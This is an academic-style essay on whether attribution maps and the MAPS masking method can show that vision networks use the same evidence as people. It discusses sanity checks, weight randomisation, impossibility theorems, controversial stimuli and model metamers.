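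## Telling a wrong network from a wrong attribution method

People may do badly on masked images because the network behind the masks relies on different evidence from people, or because the attribution method misrepresents what the network relies on. Fel (2024) faced the same two possibilities in *Sparks of Explainability*. Attribution maps were good enough for finding biases in simple settings but did little to help people understand networks in complex ones, either because the networks needed to reason more like people or because the maps revealed too little. Fel addressed the first possibility with the neural harmonizer, which changes the network, and the second with CRAFT, which extracts the concepts a network uses and estimates how much each one matters.

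### Four combinations of network and method

A comparison with people gives one score for a network and a method together, and different combinations can produce the same score.

| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the same evidence as people | Map matches people | Map usually fails to match people |
| Network uses different evidence | Map differs from people | Map may match people by accident |

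One example of a human-like network paired with a faithful attribution method comes from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which describes networks trained on images that contain both a digit and a shape. When the label depended only on the digit, the maps highlighted the digit, which a person would also need to see to name it.

An unfaithful attribution method can make a human-like network appear unlike human vision. Suppose a network recognises a dog from its black muzzle, as a person might. If black is coded as 0, input times gradient gives the muzzle a score of 0, so the map doesn't show that the network used it.

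A faithful attribution method should produce different maps for networks that have learned different things. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by shuffling the labels of a set of handwritten digits and training networks until they reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the training images and could only guess on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks.

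The most dangerous of the four cases combines a network whose strategy differs from people's with an unfaithful attribution method, because the result looks like a success. Guided backpropagation, applied to a network trained on shuffled labels, still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Anyone comparing this map with a human one would conclude that the network recognizes digits much as people do, although it has learned nothing general about them. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which involves no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

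### Randomising the weights

An experimenter can test for this kind of accident without any human data. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output to the input. After each step they compared the maps with the originals. The gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not, however much of the network they had randomised.

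For input times gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation between the maps from before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but only if the maps kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several steps of randomization.

This happens because the image is a factor in these maps. For example, if a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), multiplying it by two unrelated sets of random gradients drawn from a bell curve gives two products. Their expected correlation is 0 with signs kept and about 0.58 with signs dropped. A mask with a budget of 20 percent would show exactly the white pixels for both products.

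This matters for MAPS because its masks use absolute values, which discard the sign, the part of these maps that responded most clearly to the weights. Input times gradient and integrated gradients came second and third when Muzellec and colleagues ranked methods by how similarly networks behaved on the masks. Part of that similarity could come from the photograph. A randomisation test for MAPS should therefore compare the masks at each budget instead of the signed maps.

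Some similarity after randomisation is normal. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters and found that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge. Even a random convolutional network can therefore produce a map with visible edges. The useful measurement is how much more closely a trained network's map resembles the human one than a random network's map does.

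Whether a method passes the randomisation check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, a map that covers the bird looks reasonable for almost any network, so differences between networks are hard to see. Sarpong and Commey treat randomisation as a necessary but not sufficient check, since a method can respond to the weights and still be uninformative.

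### Why some methods redraw the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation maps survive randomizing the network's weights. The simplest network it analyzes has one layer of random filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer of random output weights. Each filter $w$ responds to a small patch $y$ of the image, and its unit is active if $w \cdot y > 0$. The map is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by the signal backpropagated from the output.

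With the ordinary gradient, that signal is as often negative as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, so the sum approaches a multiple of the average active filter. For filters drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $c$, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

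Here $\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)$ is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise. The result points in the direction of the patch $y$. Putting the patches back in place gives an approximate copy of the photograph, whatever class the map is supposed to explain.

Deconvolution also removes negative signals, but it ignores whether a unit was active. It therefore averages over all the filters, which cancel out, so in this simple network it gives noise. It recovers the image only if the network has max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small neighbourhood. That value nearly always comes from an active unit, so pooling restores the missing condition. VGG-16 has max-pooling, and in a version with random weights, both methods redrew a tabby cat in fine detail while gradient saliency gave noise.

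Training makes the copy more selective, because the convolutional layers filter out patches without useful patterns. But the maps still hardly depend on the network's decision. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the maps from Deconvolution and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. The researchers also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. Switching classes changed the maps from these two methods far less than it changed the gradient maps.

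Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related fault in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. These pass only positive contributions backwards, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches the form $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. For any starting signal $v$,

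$$Cv = (\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$$

The starting signal says which class to explain, but it can change only the scale of the map, and masks ignore scale. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16 gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". This casts doubt on the comparison by Linsley and colleagues, in which relevance propagation matched human clicks far better than a sensitivity analysis did. If they used one of the affected versions, the higher score may be the accidental kind of match. (Not all versions have the fault. One of them reduces to input times gradient in simple ReLU networks.)

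Sixt and colleagues conclude that a method which ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain a prediction. This also affects Muzellec and colleagues' finding that maps vary more between methods than between initializations. If they re-initialized only the last layer, Deconvolution and guided backpropagation would produce nearly the same maps, even if the networks behaved very differently.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps still represent the input information a network uses, but that they shouldn't be read as scores for the inputs. That would explain why guided backpropagation can pick out the relevant one of two objects, since the trained filters let that object's patterns through. But MAPS uses the maps as scores when it ranks pixels by them.

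### What newer tests measure

Other tests of faithfulness check whether the map predicts the network's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe insertion curves, which start from a blurred image and restore pixels in order of importance. If the map is faithful, the network's score for the class should rise quickly. But these partly restored images are as unlike the network's training images as masked ones are.

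Building a known answer into the test avoids part of the problem. The two-object images do this, as do the logical tasks that Schwenke and Atzmueller published in 2025. But a method may do well on an artificial task and badly on photographs.

Localisation tests use real photographs and measure how much of the map falls on the labelled object. In *Playing the Network Backward*, two ways of handling the attention layers of the same vision transformer scored 0.711 and 0.624 on such a test. High scores are desirable for many applications, but they do not show that a map is faithful. If a network recognises planes by the sky around them, a faithful map should score badly. A low localisation score can therefore reflect a fault in either the network or the method, as can a poor match with people.

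No single test has become the standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary between tasks and models. Tests for vision models disagree in the same way. Smoothed-gradient saliency changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, but in *FedXCrop* its maps stayed similar after the network's last layers were randomized. The preferred method in MAPS therefore needs to be checked separately on ConvNeXt.

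### Deconvolution is a low bar

Muzellec and colleagues tested their best method against Deconvolution in people, in monkeys and in the neural comparison. On a network with max-pooling, Deconvolution's map is partly a filtered copy of the photograph. Their method's better performance shows that a map that responds to the network's decision is better than one that hardly does, but a dozen other methods might have passed the same test.

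The comparison is even harder to interpret for people, because their masks came from ConvNeXt, which has no max-pooling and replaces ReLUs with GELUs, smooth functions of a similar shape. Captum, a software library whose method names match those in the MAPS papers, applies the Deconvolution rule only at ReLUs, so on ConvNeXt it would return the ordinary gradient. Taking absolute values would then make the "Deconvolution" masks identical to gradient saliency masks. Unless Muzellec and colleagues adapted the rule to GELUs, the human experiment may have compared smoothed gradients with unsmoothed ones. That comparison would be fairer, but it would show the benefit of averaging over noisy copies of the image, not of Deconvolution. The network that best matched the monkeys, a ResNet-50, does have ReLUs.

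A more demanding control would apply smoothed-gradient saliency to a ConvNeXt with random weights. This would keep the method and architecture that produced the best masks and remove only the training. If people did equally well with both sets of masks, training would have contributed nothing to their performance.

### Should an explanation match the brain?

The MAPS papers grew out of a proposal by Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, to judge AI explanations by how well they match explanations derived from primate behaviour and brain recordings. They argued that AI explanations have no ground truth, and that it is reasonable to expect some similarity in mechanism between networks and humans because the errors of the best networks increasingly resemble human errors. They did not claim that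 the brain is the best possible system.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already given reasons to resist this. They distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. For example, a judge might see a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasoning that never took place. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgments of quality and human labels for the right answer. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need an explanation.

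Measuring users' performance instead of their opinions doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no role in any answer. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

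Human-likeness differs slightly from plausibility. People can find a map convincing because it shows what they think they use, while MAPS measures how they perform. But the same objection applies to both. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the stamp and score badly against radiologists. Someone selecting methods by human-likeness would then reject the map that exposes the fault and choose one that highlights the lungs.

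The best reply is that explaining vision and auditing a network are different tasks. Someone studying vision wants to know which pixels people use. For that purpose, an attribution map is a hypothesis about people, and it can be right even if it misrepresents the network. Kar and colleagues allow for this use when they argue that neuroscience can pursue its own kind of interpretability independently of AI. An auditor needs to know what the network did, and the map's similarity to human strategies is irrelevant to that.

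The reply applies to only part of what Muzellec and colleagues claim. They also propose that AI research should judge explanations by "quantitative alignment with biological data", and mention medical diagnosis as an application. The objection still holds for that use. Even in vision science, an unfaithful map supports a weaker conclusion. It may predict which pixels people use, as an edge detector might, but it gives no reason to think people use them the way the network does.

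### Crossing networks with methods

To separate the two faults, an experimenter can combine every network with every method, remove unfaithful combinations, and only then bring in people. Let $h_{nm}$ be the human-likeness score for network $n$ and method $m$, for example the consistency between people's answers to the masked images and to the whole photographs. It splits into

$$h_{nm} = \mu + a_n + b_m + c_{nm}$$

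where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_n$ is how far network $n$ lies above or below it across all methods, and $b_m$ is the same for method $m$ across all networks. The interaction $c_{nm}$ is whatever is particular to the pair.

Here are invented scores for an ordinary network and one deliberately trained to rely on the background:

| | Smoothed-gradient saliency | Occlusion | Guided backpropagation |
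|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Background network | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation has the highest average score, so it would rank as the most human-like method, but it ranks first because its scores hardly differ between the networks. Once screening removes it, the ordinary network scores as more human-like under both remaining methods, by 0.40 and 0.32. The difference between networks averages 0.36, while the difference between methods is only 0.02.

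If every method that passes the screening gives a network a low score, the network is probably the problem. If the methods disagree about that network in particular, the interaction between network and method is large, and we can't tell which is wrong. This happened with the harmonized transformer, which looked far more human-like than the ordinary one under gradient saliency but not under attention rollout.

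The screening has to apply to each pair of network and attribution method, since a method can be faithful for one network and not for another. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend assessing degrees of faithfulness by model, task and type of input. A pair might have to produce different masks after randomisation, respond to a change of class and find a planted cue. The experimenter should fix the pass marks before collecting human data. Passing will not prove that a map is faithful, so some of the network effect may still come from faults that all the remaining methods share.

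*AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) skips this step. The study applied 16 attribution methods to each of four detectors of AI-generated images and compared the maps with points that 100 people had marked as suspicious in 52 fake images. The best-matching method depended on the detector, which is an interaction. But the study assumed that the original publications had already established the methods' faithfulness. One of the 16, Eigen-CAM, does not use the class score, so it would give the same map for "real" as for "fake". The study can show which maps resemble people's choices, but not whether a mismatch comes from the detector or the method.

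An object recognition experiment with four networks and four methods would have 16 pairs. With 40 photographs, 36 responses per masked image and one pixel budget, it would take 23,040 trials, fewer than Muzellec and colleagues used to make Bubbles maps. Al-Ghetaa's 2024 data already cross seven networks with ten methods. Ten answers per masked image are too few to judge a single pair, but pooling over methods gives each network about 100 answers per photograph, and pooling over networks gives each method about 70. Researchers could put the maps from that study through the screening now, then exclude answers to masks from any pair that failed.

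## Whether matching behaviour shows a matching strategy

Even a faithful map from a well-chosen network has to be connected to people, which MAPS does through behaviour. The calibration on networks was based on the idea that observers with similar strategies respond alike to the same masked images. With people, Muzellec and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, inferring from similar responses that people and a network rely on similar evidence. This inference holds only if observers with different strategies would have responded differently.

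Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that condition:

$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different})}$$

Suppose two observers are equally likely to use the same strategy or different ones, and that the behaviour of observers with the same strategy matches 90 percent of the time. If the behaviour of observers with different strategies matches only 10 percent of the time, a match raises the probability of a shared strategy from 50 to 90 percent. If their behaviour matches 60 percent of the time, a match raises that probability only to 60 percent.

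### A bird with two cues

Photographs often contain more evidence than an observer needs, so observers with different strategies often behave alike. Suppose a bird can be recognised from its beak or its wing, and a network uses only the beak. Suppose also that people use the wing but can fall back on the beak when the wing is hidden.

| Visible parts | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Beak and wing | correct, from the beak | correct, from the wing |
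| Beak only | correct | correct, by falling back |
| Wing only | guesses | correct |
| Neither | guesses | guess |

A faithful map of the network ranks the beak first, so a mask made from that map shows the beak. The network and people both recognise the bird. People do not use the beak, although this agreement naturally suggests that they do. Their responses differ from the network's only when the wing alone is visible, and a mask that follows the network's ranking never shows the wing alone.

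MAPS is somewhat protected because it relies on consistency across photographs as well as on accuracy. People's accuracy on whole photographs depends on how clear the wing is, and their accuracy on masked ones depends on how clear the beak is. If the clarity of the beak and wing were unrelated, consistency would be near zero and MAPS would not support the false conclusion. But a bird that is distant, blurred or badly lit has both an unclear beak and an unclear wing. If such shared factors account for half of the variation in each cue's clarity, the clarity of the two cues correlates at 0.5, and so does people's accuracy on the two kinds of image, apart from noise. The lowest consistency that Muzellec and colleagues found with smoothed-gradient masks was 0.40, which people could produce by falling back on cues they normally ignore. A consistency close to the noise ceiling would be much harder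 to explain this way.

MAPS is better at rejecting a candidate explanation than at confirming one, because failure on a masked image is more informative than success. If people can't recognise the bird from its beak, the beak is not enough for them, although it is enough for the network. The grey surroundings might also have confused them, but people handle missing pixels fairly well.

### Networks that predict people but disagree with one another

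The bird is invented, but Re Depaolini and Hasson found something similar in networks trained to predict human judgments. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked, after removing illustrations, art and other images not meant to look real. They took six networks already trained on other tasks, froze them, and added to each a small trainable part that predicted the average rating. They repeated this ten times per network with different random seeds and divisions of the images.

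The noise ceiling for the ratings was 0.82. The best two networks reached correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 with people, a little under 80 percent of the ceiling. The table also shows how similar the Grad-CAM maps of retrained copies were. The overlap is the number of pixels in the top 5 percent of both maps, divided by the number in the top 5 percent of at least one.

| Network | Correlation with people's ratings | Same, after removing image quality | Correlation between copies' maps | Overlap of copies' top 5 percent |
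|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The maps agreed much less between different networks. Grad-CAM maps had low to moderate correlations, and the maps from the two VGG networks were distinct from the rest. A second method hid square patches of three sizes around every pixel and recorded the change in the predicted rating. Its maps had an average correlation near zero between networks, except between the two VGGs, where it was 0.35. The third method, LIME, hides random segments of an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. Its maps also agreed little between networks, and the two VGGs again agreed most.

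The third column helps explain the disagreement. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by measuring quality. Both VGG networks did this, and their predictions contained almost nothing specific to authenticity. EfficientNetB3 did pick up something specific to authenticity, yet VGG19 matched people better. A researcher who chose between these two by how well they match people, as MAPS chooses its network, would choose VGG19 even though it relies on image quality.

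Noise alone might have produced the near-zero correlations for patch masking, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one trained copy of each network for that comparison, because computing the maps for all 60 copies would have taken about two hours per image. They also could not measure how reliable the maps were. Noise is a less likely explanation for the Grad-CAM results, which are averaged over ten copies.

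All ten copies of a network share the same frozen layers, so their high agreement is also less reassuring than it looks. *Signal or noise?* studied networks that classify electrocardiograms and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between maps from networks trained with different random seeds, although every network performed well. Even with frozen layers, the top 5 percent of pixels can differ between copies. DenseNet161's overlap of 0.41 means that two copies share roughly 58 percent of the pixels that a 5 percent mask would show.

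Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained copies raised the correlation with people to 0.73, higher than for any single network. The gain could come from averaging out noise, but it also fits with different networks picking up different parts of what people respond to. If they do, no single network's map would be the right one for people.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

In studies of people, nobody knows the true strategy, so researchers can't check whether the best-matching model is the right one. In a simulation, they can, because they choose which model produces the data. They treat that model's responses as human data and check whether the usual analysis identifies the model. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) did this for 20 vision networks.

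Their task was to pick the odd one out of three photographs. A network's internal activity gives a similarity for each pair, and the photograph outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. Researchers often improve such predictions by fitting a matrix $W$ that reweights and mixes the network's features before computing the similarities:

$$S = (XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

Each row of $X$ contains the features of one photograph, and $S$ contains the similarity between each pair of photographs. For a network with 2,048 features, $W$ has about 4.2 million entries.

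Avitan and Golan first fitted all 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments and added enough randomness to make each network's answers as variable as people's. They then used one network to generate new answers, refitted all 20 to these answers from scratch, and recorded which one predicted held-out answers best. For each amount of data, they repeated this 30 times with each network as the generator. Guessing would identify the right network 5 percent of the time. The analysis identified it less than half of the time with 100,000 simulated judgments, and still less than 80 percent of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were also systematic. A ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained to match images with text often predicted the answers best when another network had generated them.

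Refitting removes the differences that the comparison is supposed to detect. Suppose one network gives shape three times as much weight as colour, another does the reverse, and people weight them equally. Without refitting, both networks make characteristic mistakes. After refitting, both weight shape and colour equally and make the same predictions, so the data cannot show which network started closer to people. In the human data, the 20 networks predicted between 37 and 54 percent of choices correctly without refitting and between 51 and 60 percent with the full matrix. They all improved, but the gap between best and worst shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. In the simulations, restricting the fit made it easier to identify the right network but made predictions less accurate.

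Most of MAPS avoids this problem. Muzellec and colleagues trained the last layer of each network on object labels rather than human answers, so no network was trained to resemble people. The correlation between accuracy patterns has no adjustable weights either, but the neural comparison does, because it fits a weighted sum of a network's features to every recording site. The problem also affects the authenticity study, where each trainable part had at least half a million parameters and was trained on about 950 images. Having so many parameters for so few images may explain some of the disagreement between maps in that study, so the disagreement need not be as severe for networks that were never trained on human data.

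Even without refitting, MAPS may not identify the right candidate, because 40 photographs may be too few. A simulation could measure how often it does. One network would stand in for the human participants and classify the masked images from all 132 combinations of network and method, with 36 answers per image sampled from its own probabilities. The researcher would then count how often the masks made from that network's own maps rank first. Smoothed-gradient and Deconvolution masks from the same network should be fairly easy to tell apart, but masks from two networks that share a method may not be. As Avitan and Golan point out for their own work, success in such a test is necessary but not sufficient, because the true human strategy is not among the candidates.

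### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two mathematical results limit what an attribution map can reveal, even about a network whose internals are fully accessible. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

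With only one feature, completeness determines the score. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the feature's actual value is 1. One model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. Another model's output rises from 0 to 2 over the same range and then falls, passing through 1 when the feature reaches 1. The feature's score is 1 for both models, but increasing the feature slightly above 1 has no effect on the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends only on the difference in output between the two endpoints, so it can't show how the output changes near either of them.

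The theorem extends this to many features. Imagine using only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near an image, for example that it ignores a feature or that it responds to it. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

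$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof needs some of the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question. It also needs the class of models to be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks made of ReLUs are rich enough.

This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and changing one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, gradient saliency and smoothed gradients all did about as well as guessing. On tabular datasets, LIME, gradient saliency and smoothed gradients sometimes did much better. The image result concerns single pixels, though,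 and a method that ranks neighbouring pixels almost at random may still pick out the right region.

The theorem does not cover smoothed-gradient saliency, which is not complete. Plain gradients are guaranteed to show how a model responds to sufficiently small changes. But a mask replaces a pixel with grey, which is usually a large change, so the guarantee does not apply to masked images.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance to a model can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, and is unrelated to the sums above. If two features carry the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second.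 A ranking that orders the pair faithfully has to reverse between these models, so a stable ranking has to leave the pair tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, retraining changed the order of some features in 68 percent of them.

Their result is about overall importance across a dataset, not pixels in one photograph, but the same thing could happen with beaks and wings. Two training runs might produce equally accurate networks, one that uses beaks and one that uses wings. A mask with a small budget would show only the part that its network uses. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. For MAPS, this would mean averaging the maps of fully retrained networks before masking, so that both parts get similar scores and neither disappears by chance.

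### What masking adds

Muzellec and colleagues answer much of this well by describing masking as a causal test. MAPS masks parts of the image and measures the effect, whereas most of these results concern predictions for whole images, or maps computed from a single model. Two observers may agree on whole photographs for unrelated reasons but disagree when most of the photograph is hidden. A study that only correlates predictions with ratings cannot catch a wrong explanation this way.

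Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that querying a system repeatedly with altered inputs works where complete and linear attribution fails. Suppose a model either ignores changes of up to $\delta$ in a feature or responds to some of them by at least $\varepsilon$, and its output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the feature. Testing $n$ random changes never gives a false alarm, and it detects the response with probability

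$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L$ = 1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.05, five queries are enough to detect it 92 percent of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Suppose a photograph has ten useful parts, each of which can be visible or hidden, giving 1,024 combinations. Testing the whole photograph covers one of them. Six masks from one map add at most six more, all following a single order of importance because each mask contains all the smaller ones. Two observers who agree on these seven combinations can differ on any of the other 1,017. Most of those differences would be of little interest, but some would concern which part an observer normally relies on.

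The masks do rule out some explanations. If people recognise objects from 5 percent of the pixels, they can't need anything in the other 95 percent. And if people are clearly more accurate with one map's masks than with another's, the first map selects pixels that are more useful to them, provided the masks are similar in shape. Muzellec and colleagues sometimes claim only this much, as when they write that MAPS tests whether removing features has consistent consequences across systems. Their broader claim, that MAPS recovers the strategies behind human recognition, requires masks that would have revealed a different strategy if people had used one.

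Hiding only the beak would reduce the network to chance, while people would still use the wing. A mask from a second network that relies on wings would show that people don't need the beak. Neither mask would show which cue people prefer when both are visible, because a mask tests what an observer can do with the parts that remain. To find that out, the experimenter has to make the cues disagree, for example in a picture with a bird's beak and an aeroplane's wings. "Bird" and "plane" are both among the ten categories in the MAPS task. The network would answer "bird" and people would answer "plane", and neither answer could be due to a preferred cue being hidden.

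### Images on which candidates disagree

Experimenters can also search for such conflicts automatically. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) generate images that two networks classify differently. A person's answer can match at most one of the two networks, so every image counts against at least one of them.

Ordinary test images rarely reveal differences in strategy, because accurate networks mostly give the same answers on them. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, its answers would closely match people's.

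To generate an image that network A classifies as $a$ and network B as $b$, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to increase the score

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1 - p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1 - p_B(a)\,\}$$

where $p_A(a)$ is the probability that network A gives to $a$ being in the image. Suppose A gives 0.90 to "7" and 0.10 to "3", while B gives 0.15 to "7" and 0.80 to "3". The four terms are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is 0.80. If both networks saw a 7, B's probability for "3" would be low and so would the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

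In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. The 720 images comprised 20 for each pair among nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. People rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, so they could also reject all ten. They saw no digit in many of the images made from pairs of ordinary classifiers, which counted against both networks in the pair. The network that best predicted people's ratings had learned what each digit looks like, not just how to tell digits apart. In a second experiment with small colour photographs, a hybrid of the two approaches predicted people's answers best. No network fully explained people's answers in either experiment.

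Testing people on images that the candidate networks classify differently would be a stricter way to choose the network for MAPS than measuring consistency on whole photographs. If ConvNeXt and VGG-16, for example, disagreed about an image that people could recognise, people's answer could support at most one of them. The method works best with recognisable images, and people's reactions to synthetic noise may be weak evidence of how they see photographs. It also doesn't involve attribution maps, so it can't distinguish between two attribution methods applied to the same network.

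An experimenter could apply the same idea to masks by taking any two maps, finding the photographs where their top 5 percent of pixels overlap least, and showing people both masks. With 40 photographs and 36 answers per mask, this would take 2,880 trials. Muzellec and colleagues didn't choose their 40 photographs this way, so many may have had similar masks under both methods, which would make any difference between the methods look smaller. If people did equally well with both masks on photographs where the masks barely overlap, this would be direct evidence that the photographs contain redundant cues.

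Avitan and Golan recommend such stimuli as one way to tell models apart again. Golan and other colleagues had already extended the approach in 2022 to judgments of how different two faces look, using Bayesian methods to choose the most informative images.

### Small steps along a network's gradient

Masking hides pixels, but an experimenter can also change all of them slightly in the direction that most affects a network. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's score for "bird", and let $h$ be the corresponding gradient of people's probability of answering "bird". Nobody can compute $h$ directly. But if an experimenter moves the image a short distance $\eta$ along $g$, people's probability changes by about

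$$\eta\,\frac{h \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert} = \eta\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Taking a step of the same length along another network's gradient, or along the smoothed gradient of the same network, changes only $\cos\theta$. Comparing how much people's answers shift therefore shows which gradient is closer to the human one, without anyone having to measure $h$.

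This needs far fewer trials than estimating a human map pixel by pixel. If a step lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75, pooling about 870 answers to each version across photographs gives the difference a standard error of 0.02. A random direction would be a weak baseline, because its cosine with $h$ is typically about 0.003 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran experiments of this type in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Small image changes designed to mislead ordinary networks had little effect on how people categorised the images. Changes of the same size designed with robustified networks, which are trained to resist such changes, strongly disrupted people's answers and could push them towards a chosen category. In the formula's terms, the gradients of robustified networks appear much closer to people's. Muzellec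 and colleagues describe their candidates as networks with standard supervised or self-supervised training, so adding a robustified network would be an obvious next step.

People are somewhat sensitive to ordinary networks' gradients. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of a photograph, each changed towards a different category, and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat. People chose the version changed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers attribute this mainly to statistical properties of natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to, rather than to the details of a network's architecture. An above-chance effect is therefore weak evidence for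 any particular network, and it is more useful to compare candidate networks with each other.

The test applies only to attribution methods that show whether to make each pixel lighter or darker. A map of absolute values can show only where to change the image. Smoothed gradients qualify if their signs are kept, but MAPS discards the signs before it makes its masks. The test also uses small changes to an intact photograph, so a method could do well on it and still rank pixels badly for masking.

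### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A masked image keeps everything in the selected pixels, including information the network does not use. Suppose a network recognises a bird from the texture of its feathers and a person recognises it from the shape of its wing. A mask that shows the wing preserves both cues, so the network and the person both recognise the bird. No choice of pixels can separate the two cues, because they occupy the same place.

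Model metamers can separate them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, choose a stage $k$ of a network and look for a new image $x'$ that produces almost the same activity there as a natural image $x$:

$$h_k(x') \approx h_k(x)$$

The method starts from a noise image and adjusts it until its activities at stage $k$, written $h_k$, match those of the original image. Everything the network computes after stage $k$ depends only on $h_k$, so its later stages respond to both images in the same way. If the network discards the same information as people, people should recognise the new image too.

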